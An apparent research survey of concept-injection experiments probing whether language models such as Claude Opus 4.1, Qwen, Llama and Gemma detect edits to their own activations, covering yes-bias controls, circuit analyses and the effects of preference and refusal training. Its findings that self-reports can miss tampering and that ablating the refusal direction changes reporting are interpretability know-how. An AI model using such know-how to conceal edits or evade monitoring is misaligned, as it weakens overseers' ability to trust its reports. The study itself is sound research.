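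In a separate comparison of five types of concept (famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs), Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but had some successes with every type. The differences between types could come from a detector that covers some directions better than others, or from differences in the length of the vectors, since Lindsey used strength 2 throughout.

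### Whether the injection simply produces "yes"

To test whether injection made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, or less confident in "no", Lindsey injected the same concept vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it had a physical form. The share of "yes" answers did not rise. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2, which he used in the main experiment.

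This makes a general push towards "yes" less likely in Opus 4.1. The control is weaker if the model is more certain of "no" on these questions than on the injection question, because the same push would then change fewer answers. Researchers working with open models have since pursued this objection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes an argument for the detection test, which is that a vector for a concept like "ocean" has no direct connection to the idea of injection.

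Lindsey also considered that the vector may make the model more likely to talk about oceans, and that answering "yes" to detecting an injected thought gives it an easy way to do so. He therefore changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention the ocean after either answer, but it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

The model did much worse when the prompt did not mention injections. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 20% of runs without an injection and 42% of runs with one. Only 2 of the 50 runs with an injection suggested introspective awareness. In one, with "amphitheaters" injected, the model described "architectural spaces" and echoes. In the other, with "memories" injected, it described different textures of remembering.

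The rise in affirmative answers from 20% to 42% shows that the edit affected the answer, but these answers rarely identified the concept Lindsey had injected. They are also unreliable evidence of an edit. If half of all runs were edited, about 68% of the affirmative answers would come from edited runs, compared with 50% if the model were guessing. The original prompt seems to help by telling the model what kind of event to report and how often to expect it.

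Lindsey also tested whether the model confuses an injected concept with text it has read. He injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model in separate runs either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At moderate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both. All the models did better than chance, although removing the words "Answer immediately" substantially reduced the Opus models' performance. So the injection need not overwrite the text. But Lindsey did not ask the model, in this test or the main experiment, whether a concept came from the text or from an edit. Singh and colleagues found that models often missed this distinction.

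### An edit that makes an anomaly disappear

In the experiments so far, the injected concept itself was out of place. Lindsey also designed an experiment in which the injection made a prefill seem less out of place. A prefill is text that a user inserts into the conversation as if the model had written it.

The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind, but forces an unrelated answer, such as "bread" for a sentence about a crooked painting. The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that word or said it by accident. Claude models usually say they didn't mean to.

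Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector injected over the tokens of the sentence, before the forced answer. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. He measured the change over 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with two main controls. In one, he injected an unrelated word to test whether any edit would have the same effect. In the other, he injected "bread" only after the forced answer, while the user asked about it, and this had no similar effect.

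One explanation is that the model compares the word in its answer with the word it had been about to say. Let q be a vector that represents the forced word, and h an earlier activation that holds the model's planned answer. A simple check would accept the word if q·h is above a threshold of 2. Without an injection, q·h might be 0.5, so the model disowns "bread". If the "bread" vector v satisfies q·v = 1, injecting it at strength 2 gives

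q·(h + 2v) = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5

and the word passes. An unrelated vector with q·v = 0 leaves the score at 0.5. Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads could make such a comparison, but he did not locate the mechanism.

The edit makes the model's state match the forced word but no longer match the sentence. The user asks only about the word, so the model's answer expresses less suspicion after the edit. An outside test of the earlier activations could still find the injection. A model's statement that nothing unusual happened is therefore weak evidence that nobody edited it, especially if the edit matches the output in question.

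The experiment doesn't prove that the model consulted an intention. The injection may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, which would also make "bread" a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, but a model can copy a sentence correctly while misrepresenting its topic. Both explanations require the model to use its earlier activations, because recomputing the answer from the unedited text would give the same result as without the injection.

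Injection had the strongest effect at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injection two thirds of the way through, which had worked best in the other experiments, was ineffective here. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

### The anomaly-detector hypothesis

Identification is easier to explain than detection. Steering a model towards "dust" makes it more likely to talk about dust, so once it has reported detecting a thought, it will tend to name the right one. Detection needs a further computation that produces a "yes" when an unexpected concept is present.

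Lindsey proposes that this computation may be an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from what the context predicts. A simple version needs only one MLP layer. For a direction w, a neuron could compute

u = ReLU(w·h − θ)

where the threshold θ is just above the normal value of w·h. The neuron stays at zero in ordinary runs and becomes active when an edit pushes the state far enough along w. Another neuron with the opposite weights could detect a push the other way, which would explain why negated vectors work.

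A fixed threshold isn't enough, however, because "ocean" is normal in a conversation about sailing and unexpected in one about tax. The detector would have to compare h with an estimate based on the context:

r = h − ĥ(context)

A large r along a monitored direction would then indicate an anomaly. Attention could supply the information for this estimate from earlier tokens, so the detector could respond even to states that are unusual only for their context.

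The results suggest that any detector of this kind covers only some directions. Suppose it measures the length of a shift within a limited subspace, and concept vectors lie entirely inside that subspace. On average, a fraction k/d of a random vector's squared length lies there, where k is the number of monitored dimensions and d is the total. A random vector four times as long as a concept vector would therefore give an equal signal if k/d were 1/16. Since random vectors of that length produced fewer reports, the monitored subspace would have to contain less than about 6% of the dimensions. This estimate assumes a very simple detector, but it shows how a language model could miss large edits in most directions.

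It is unclear why training would produce such a detector, since the models never encountered concept injection. Lindsey infers that the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. He suggests that the mechanism behind the prefill results developed because tracking whether earlier text was likely helps a model predict what comes next, and because detecting words that users have written into its responses helps it resist attempts to get around its safety training.

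### Later results on Claude

Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but the other models' performance did not closely follow their general capability. In Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey discusses whether more powerful models will introspect better and says "there's not a clear trend line".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, applies a version of the protocol to Sonnet 4.5. It uses the Jacobian lens, a method that finds, for each token in the vocabulary, a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token now or later, averaged over many contexts. The researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected an injected thought and let the model fill in the concept. Without an injection, its most likely choice was "elephant".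 When they injected the direction for another word during the user's turn, the model named that word in most trials. Injecting "lightning" did not make the model mention lightning earlier in the answer.

They then split each ordinary concept vector into a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions, which held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same length before injecting them. The lens part produced correct reports nearly as often as the pure lens directions did, while the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. How easily the model can name an edit of a given length can therefore depend on whether the edit lies along directions that the model can readily put into words.

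This could also help explain the weak effect of random vectors, most of which would lie outside those directions. But the researchers supplied the claim of detection themselves, so the experiment measures identification. It gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for Sonnet 4.5 to compare with the 20% and zero for Opus 4.1.

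## Replications in open models and the yes-bias objection

Only Anthropic can edit the activations of its Claude models, so other researchers have repeated Lindsey's experiment on models whose weights anyone can download, and have added controls that he did not use. The meaning of their results depends on how we interpret a model's "yes" to the question "Do you detect an injected thought?"

### What a "yes" can measure

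Let z be the model's score, or logit, for "yes" as its next token minus its logit for "no". If these were the only two options, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An injection can change z in several ways:

change in z = g + q + d

Here g is a push towards "yes" on any question, q is an extra push on questions framed like the one about injected thoughts, and d is the part due to detecting the edit. Together, g and q are the yes-bias. The sum is a simplification, because the parts may interact, but it shows what each control can rule out. Factual questions like Lindsey's, where the right answer is "no", measure g. To measure q, researchers need a question with the same framing as the detection question but a correct answer of "no".

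Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that g, the general shift toward "yes", explained the whole effect in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept over the tokens of one sentence and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They then repeated the injections with factual questions. Without an injection, z, the log-odds of "yes", was −3.96 on the detection question, or a 1.9% chance of "yes". At the first layer and the highest strength, injection raised z by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes correlated at 0.999 and differed by −0.01 on average.

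Without the factual questions, the model would have seemed to detect injections with 97.3% accuracy at that setting. But this figure is based on comparing z with its usual value, not on counting "yes" answers. The average z was −3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77, so the model still favoured "no" on average.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, whose test on small models gave a similar result, leaves open whether larger models have the same problem.

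### Detection rates in two large models

Lederman and Mahowald ran Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They used his 50 concepts and 771 more, and Claude 3 Haiku graded the answers. The rates below leave out garbled and off-topic answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
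| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest rate of correct identification | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Reports in unedited runs | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

With so few unedited runs, the true false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. The best detection rates are far above these limits, but the worst are below them.

A general push towards "yes" does not explain the high rates. Lederman and Mahowald took the ten concepts that each model had reported most often and injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions, with 750 runs per question. Qwen said "yes" less than 1% of the time to 14 of the 20 questions. Of the questions it normally answered with "no", only the one about whether it had a special interest in fruits showed a large rise, to 22.7%.

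The framing of the question had a much larger effect. In one control, the steered model read a transcript of the experiment and was asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. At many layers, it said "yes" about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. In other controls, the experimenter claimed to give the model an impossible experience on half the trials. In 29% of trials at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said it could feel its hands. At the same setting, in 16.3% of coherent trials, it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

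At the layers where reports about another model were rare, reports of an injected thought were more common than any of the false claims. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that the effect is real at those layers. But the size of d is hard to estimate. Subtracting 29% from the average detection rate at layer 30 leaves about 25 percentage points, some of which may still be due to bias. The model may start out more certain that it has no hands than that it has no injected thought, in which case the same bias toward yes would produce fewer false claims about hands.

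Some "yes" answers in the controls could come from real detection rather than a bias toward "yes". A model that detects something unusual may attribute it to whatever the question mentions, such as another model or a new sense of touch. This explanation is harder to apply to the cow.

An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper found more reports about the model itself than about another model, and treated this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in this reading because the prompt about another model was much longer, and a similarly long prompt about the model itself also reduced reports at early layers. With a short prompt about another model, false reports about that model became much more common, though often still less common than reports about the model itself.

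### Detecting something without knowing what

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8%). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In ordinary use, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word, which suggests that it is a default answer. Llama gives it only 0.01%, so a default explains Llama's guesses less well. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more positive than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected.

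They conclude that detection is content-agnostic. On this account, the model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and it names the right concept only because steering makes that concept more likely to appear in its answer. They compare this with a 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people invent explanations for mental processes they cannot observe.

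The wrong guesses alone are weaker evidence than they seem. The grader had instructions to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood as the injected concept, such as "food" for "hamburger". A guess counted as wrong only if it had no clear connection with the concept, so the wrong guesses had to be unrelated to it, whatever the mechanism. The rate of correct answers, which includes the near misses, is more informative. At layer 30, it was about 41% of Llama's detection rate, so Llama's answers often did reflect the content of the injection. It is still unclear whether that content came from detection or from the injection steering the words of the answer.

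Three further experiments address this question:

- **Priming.** Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1% to 23.8% at layer 35) and detection by up to 11.4 points (from 22.7% to 34.1% at layer 75). Identification gained more than detection at every layer in both models. The visible word did not produce any reports without an injection.
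- **Steering only the prompt.** They stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection rates hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept less often when the injection was at layer 50 or above.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct ones appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. In many answers, the first token already showed whether the model would claim detection.

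The timing results fit the content-agnostic account well. Steering continued throughout the answer, so the vector could introduce the concept at any later word. A hint helps the model name the concept more than it helps it detect the injection, but a detector that registered some content could also benefit from a hint. Stopping the steering early made no significant difference to mentions of the concept at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Qwen reported injections much more often about itself than about another model. The experiment therefore separates detection from naming mainly at layers where it is less clear that the model detects anything.

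### Asking about an edit to earlier text

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the steering before they asked the question. Their method uses the key–value cache, a store of vectors that a transformer computes for each token and reads again, through attention, when it processes later tokens. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers, and proceeded as follows:

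1. They ran the first user message and a fixed reply through the model while adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42.
2. They kept the resulting cache and switched the steering off.
3. They added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and began its answer with "The answer is".
4. They read the probability of "yes" as the next token, without generating any text.

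The words are the same with and without an injection, so the model cannot infer the edit from a strange answer of its own. The steering does not act on the question's tokens, but it could influence the answer indirectly because later tokens attend to the edited cache.

By default, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a text that explains how the cache carries information forward and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this text, the probability averaged over nine concepts was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. On the logit scale (z), injection added about 0.4 without the text and 4.4 with it. The text therefore did more than make the model readier to say "yes", which would have raised z by a similar amount with and without injection.

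Other wordings worked about as well or better. The precise question with the accurate text gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 70%, while a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% without any background text and 84% with meaningless filler text. A prompt that falsely described the edit as a change to the model's weights worked about as well as the accurate description, which suggests the model could not tell how the researchers had changed it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the accurate text lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of unedited runs.

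The controls for yes-bias gave mixed results. On factual questions with clear answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is a weak test. If that probability starts at 0.002%, adding 4.4 to z raises it only to about 0.16%, even though the same push could cause a large change on another question. On questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, though not with the accurate background text, this increase was larger than the one on the question about injection.

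Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so length alone can't explain the effect. As in Lindsey's experiment, however, random vectors may affect later layers less in general.

### Information about the injected concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the cache let the model tell the nine concepts apart. They gave it a numbered list of the concepts in random order and read the probabilities of the digits. The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is

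I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

where H is uncertainty in bits. A perfect score for nine equally likely concepts would be log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The score was 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 bits with the accurate background text. For comparison, sorting the concepts without error into groups of four and five would give 0.99 bits.

The information was unevenly spread:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average across all nine concepts |
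|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" and "truth" were partly default answers, as "apple" was for Qwen3-235B. But a fixed default cannot produce mutual information, because it is the same for every injection. A push towards "yes" cannot produce it either, because the answers are digits.

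These figures come from layer 62, where the information was close to its peak, so they measure what the later layers carry rather than what the model would report in its final output. Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The highest score in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt under which the model detected edits no better than chance, so the layers can carry the concept even when the model's answer gives no sign of an edit.

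The result is therefore compatible with content-agnostic detection, since a model could carry information about the concept without using it to decide whether an injection took place. Detection and identification may share a mechanism in some models but not in others. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), but there was no significant correlation in the two larger models tested.

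### A signal that fades before the answer

Both groups used the logit lens, which takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the step that normally turns the final activation into token scores. This roughly shows which token the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the signal first appeared at around layer 48, well above the edited layers. The gap between runs with and without an injection was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The signal then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in runs where their models answered that nothing had happened. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in unedited runs, and an appendix to their paper reports much larger increases. On factual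 questions, injection mostly left this ratio unchanged or lowered it, so a general yes-bias doesn't explain the rise.

However, the lens is a measurement by the researcher, and the last layers may lower "yes" as a normal part of selecting an answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may discourage claims of unusual abilities, that such claims may be rare in the training text, or that the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. They did not test these explanations.

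A better prompt will not always get a model to report an edit. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that change a model's behaviour and can still be decoded at the point where the model forms its answer. The model can learn to name these states without error. Without that training, however, no test protocol produced more reports than matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

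### Questions that do not allow a "yes"

A simple way to avoid yes-bias is to ask *where* the injection was. If an injection adds the same amount c to the score of every possible answer, the ranking of the answers does not change:

argmaxᵢ (zᵢ + c) = argmaxᵢ zᵢ

Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and asked the model for that sentence's number. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that a preference for particular numbers would not raise its accuracy. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2, compared with 10% by chance. In a second task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy reached 83% at layer 3, compared with 50% by chance.

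Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made at later layers. Accuracy at locating the injection fell to chance or below at layers 11 to 20, and accuracy at comparing strengths averaged 47% at layers 15 to 30. Hahami and colleagues' explanation is that the model needs time to process the edit. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer shifted their attention most towards the edited sentence. But the correct answer emerged gradually. In a version with five sentences, the logit lens gave the right number 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the difference between the edited and unedited runs shrank from layer to layer.

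The model showed no sign of detecting the edit when asked a yes-or-no question, but it could use the edit to answer a different question. Because the prompt said that one sentence contained an injection, these tasks do not test whether the model would detect an edit unprompted. Drawing the model's attention to an unusual sentence might be enough to make it more likely to answer with that sentence's number.

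The table sets out how the main findings fare against the yes-bias objection.

| Finding | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers in Llama 3.1 8B | No | Factual questions show the same shift |
| "Yes" answers in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B at layers where they say the same about another model | No | The framing of the question may explain them |
| "Yes" answers in Qwen3-235B at its best layers | In part | They outnumber false claims about hands and cows |
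| Rise to 39.9% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | In part | The effect exceeds that on confusing questions, but the factual controls are weak |
| 1.05 bits about the injected concept | Yes | The answers are digits, but they show information in a late layer, not a report |
| Locating injections and comparing their strengths | Yes | An equal push on every answer leaves the ranking unchanged |

### Edited activations or merely unusual ones

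Even a "yes" free of bias may reflect an unusual state rather than an edit, so Singh and colleagues added prompt-only trials. In this "gaslight" condition, they put about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with X" before the description of the experiment.

When it had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting nothing, Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection in ordinary control trials. It reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of gaslight trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also reported injections in gaslight trials.

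Singh and colleagues then added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one version of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model often reported that something had happened, but it was almost as likely to attribute this to the prompt as to an edit. Singh and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with generic anomaly detection. They argue that success on a yes-or-no test cannot establish introspection, but they do not claim that the models lack it.

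The test has weaknesses of its own. In 55% of the gaslight trials, the model said that nothing had happened, even though the gaslight text was in plain view. The model may simply be bad at this classification task, in which case its confusion is weak evidence about its access to hidden states. Singh and colleagues also reported the layer and strength at which each model detected injections most accurately, and for Llama 3.1 70B this was layer 2. An edit so close to the input may have much the same effect as different words in the prompt, which would make the two hard to tell apart.

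The strongest reply is that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations can be a form of introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that it qualifies if the report meets Lindsey's criteria of grounding and internality and does not just translate the change into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add that text also changes hidden states, so a model that confuses the two interventions may have access to its state without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues largely grant this point, saying that a genuine monitor could be unaware of where a state came from. But they still see no evidence that the model represents its state *as* a state, rather than just responding to it, and no result in these experiments provides any.

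Whichever definition one prefers, the gaslight condition shows that Gemma's reports of edits are less trustworthy than its results on ordinary prompts suggest. Its false-positive rate on those prompts was zero, but if half of its trials had contained an injection and half the gaslight text, only about 18% of its reports would have been correct. Estimating the false-positive rate therefore requires unedited runs with strange prompts as well as ordinary ones.

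## The components that turn an edit into a report

When a model reports an injected thought, a changed vector in one layer has altered a word in the output. Two studies traced the path from vector to word by editing the components along it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al.) examined free-form answers from Gemma 3 27B, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun et al.) gave three smaller models a multiple-choice task. Both found components that normally keep the answer at "no" or "none" but can switch when a thought is injected.

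### What Gemma reports

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of Gemma's 62 and asked Lindsey's question. Gemma reported an injection in 38% of trials on average. The rate was at least 90% for 55 concepts, including "garlic" at 100%, and zero for 63, including "silk" and "irony".

Longer vectors were not easier to detect, even though they make larger edits. The correlation between a vector's length and its detection rate was −0.15. This suggests that the detector does not measure the size of the edit.

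Each question starts with a trial number, and unedited runs produced no reports when that number was between 1 and 10. Some other numbers lead Gemma to falsely report an injection. "Trial 30", for example, reliably produces a report about apples.

### Is there a single "yes" direction?

Some concept vectors might simply point along a direction that makes "yes" more likely. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32% and computed the direction d from the average rarely detected vector to the average often detected one. They then split each concept vector into its component along d and the remainder:

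v = (v·d)d + r

They replaced one of the two parts with the same part from a concept in the other group. If only d mattered, exchanging the component along d would swap the groups' detection rates, and exchanging r would leave them unchanged.

| Concepts | Original vector | Component along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

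Both parts mattered about equally. The direction d therefore explains some, but far from all, of the differences between concepts. It seems to separate plain factual content from vague or uncertain content, since it promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other.

A second test took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. If a single "yes" direction caused the reports, these two edits would push opposite ways along it, so at most one should trigger a report. Both triggered reports in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often detected concepts and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of rarely detected ones.

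A single linear direction can't fully explain these results, but a bias that works in both directions remains possible, because a strong enough push either way might disrupt a default "no".

### Transcoders

To find out what happens between the injection and the answer, Macar and colleagues removed the injection's effect on one layer at a time by replacing that layer's output with its average from unedited runs. Doing this to the MLP in layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Doing it to attention layers had little effect.

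They then looked inside the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP. An SAE rebuilds an activation from features of that same activation, whereas a transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output:

MLP(h) ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ

Each feature fᵢ responds to some pattern in the input and adds its direction dᵢ to the output. This lets researchers follow a computation from one feature to the next. The transcoders came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection and had about 262,000 features per layer.

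Macar and colleagues changed a feature from its current value F to a target value T by adding (T − F)d to the MLP's real output. Like an additive SAE edit, this keeps the part of the output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They use "ablating" a feature in an edited run to mean returning it to its value without an injection, which may be higher than its value in the edited run.

### Gates and evidence carriers

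Macar and colleagues ranked features by how strongly they directly favoured "No" over "Yes" at the end of the prompt, and called the top 200 "gate candidates". Many of these are most active when there is no injection, and become less active as an injection gets stronger in either direction. For the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, the correlation between activation and the size of the injection was −0.85.

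Restoring the gates to their uninjected values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their injected values into unedited runs raised it to at most 25.1%. The 200 features that most strongly favoured "Yes" had almost no effect in either test. So an injection seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening "no".

Macar and colleagues attribute the drop in the gates' activity to evidence carriers, features that become more active as the injection grows in a particular direction. These carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and other informal phrases.

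A simple example shows how such features could create the gates' response. Let s be the strength of an injection along one direction, with one carrier for each sign:

c₊ = ReLU(s), c₋ = ReLU(−s)

gate = ReLU(4 − c₊ − c₋) = ReLU(4 − |s|)

The gate is at 4 without an injection and falls to 1 at both s = 3 and s = −3. With carriers for many directions, the same gate could respond to many concepts.

Tests of the carriers support this arrangement, though no small group of carriers is decisive. Returning 441,000 carriers to their uninjected values lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and detection fell gradually as more were returned. Copying all of them into unedited runs raised detection only to about 10.5%. In tests on six concepts, restoring the carriers roughly doubled the activation of the top-ranked gate, while restoring features with weak links to the gate left it nearly unchanged. Macar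 and colleagues see a parallel with the fine-tuned models of Fonseca Rivera and Africa, in which successive layers rotate different injected vectors towards one shared direction.

The carriers also hold more information about the concept than the gates do. When the researchers wrote the beginning of Gemma's answer, including the claim of detection, Gemma named the right concept in 57.7% of trials. Restoring the gates reduced this to 46.2%, and restoring the carriers to 38.3%. Detection and identification therefore rely on partly different components.

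It is less clear how specific the gates are to injections. Macar and colleagues selected them because they promote the answer "No", so it is unsurprising that strengthening them reduces "yes" answers. The texts that activate the gates most are ordinary, including a customer's question about watermarks followed by "No". An injection that weakens the gates might also affect answers to other questions, but the circuit tests used only the question about injections. Factual questions, which the replications used to control for yes-bias, would show whether injections weaken the gates there too.

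### Preference training supplies the default "no"

Gemma's base model, before any post-training, could not distinguish edited from unedited runs. It reported an injection in 42.3% of unedited runs and about 40% of edited ones. The top-ranked gate also responded much more weakly to injection strength in this model.

Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage at which the ability appears by testing OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy after each stage. The model still gave many false positives after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. The first stage with almost none was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

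They then trained the supervised version further on 5,000 preference pairs, using the pairs in different ways.

| Version of OLMo | Detection rate minus false-positive rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Released after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Further trained to imitate the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Further trained with DPO, preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Further trained with DPO | +14.4 |
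| Released after DPO | +9.8 |

The negative scores mean these versions reported an injection less often when there was one. Injections can make answers incoherent, and the grader counted incoherent answers as denials, which may explain some of this.

The subject of the preference pairs hardly mattered, since every subject the researchers tried, including mathematics, code and following instructions, produced some discrimination. They found that the contrast between a better and a worse answer was what mattered, but did not establish how it produces the gates. The contrast plausibly contributes by giving the model a stable "no" for an injection to switch off. DPO does not fully explain Gemma's discrimination, however. It produced a difference of at most 4.6 points when applied to Gemma's base model, compared with 38.2 for Google's own post-trained version.

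### Refusal training hides some detections

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may suppress correct reports. To test this, Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. At injection strength 2, the results for Gemma were:

| | Normal model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
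| Detection rate | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Detected and correctly named | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.0% | 7.3% |

Detection increased much more than false positives did, so a general readiness to say "yes" does not explain the increase. But the false positives would still matter where edits are rare. If one run in a hundred had an injection, only about 8% of the modified model's reports of an injection would be correct.

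Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, also improved, although OLMo gained little at strength 2. Removing a random direction of matched size usually did not help. Fine-tuning the models to affirm that they have internal states usually raised detection with few false positives, but fine-tuning them on emotional language mostly produced false positives.

The gates do not seem to be refusal features themselves. They still responded to injections after Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction, and the layer 45 MLP remained the most important component.

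Macar and colleagues revealed even more unused ability by training a single vector to make Gemma report injections correctly. They added this vector to the MLP output at layer 29 in every run. On 100 concepts left out of training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. The improvement was narrow, however, and the same vector reduced Gemma's ability to recognise text that someone else had written into its answers from 36.3% to 16.1%.

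### Finding the edited token

Zou and colleagues use a multiple-choice question instead of free-form answers, so they don't need a grader. Their prompt lists ten tokens, each with a label such as a digit or letter. They edit the activation at one token or at none, and the model must answer with that token's label or "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model cannot infer the edit from its own earlier output.

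They tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The edit is

h ← h + α‖h‖v

where v is a concept vector of length 1. The chosen strengths were 3 for Qwen, 6 for Llama and 5 for Gemma, at or near the first layer. The added vector was therefore three to six times as long as the token's own activation. If the two are perpendicular, rescaling in the next layer leaves the original content at only 16–32% of its usual strength.

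The models scored well above the 10% expected from guessing a position, but some were unreliable when there was no edit. The averages below cover six types of label: digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order.

| Model | Correct position after an edit | Correct "none" without an edit | Worst label type for "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% | 73.3% (shuffled words) |
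| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% | 13.33% (shuffled digits) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 50.0% (shuffled words) |

Each type of label had 30 unedited prompts. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only four. In that setting, an answer that names a position is almost no evidence of an edit, even though Llama names the right position in 35.7% of edited runs.

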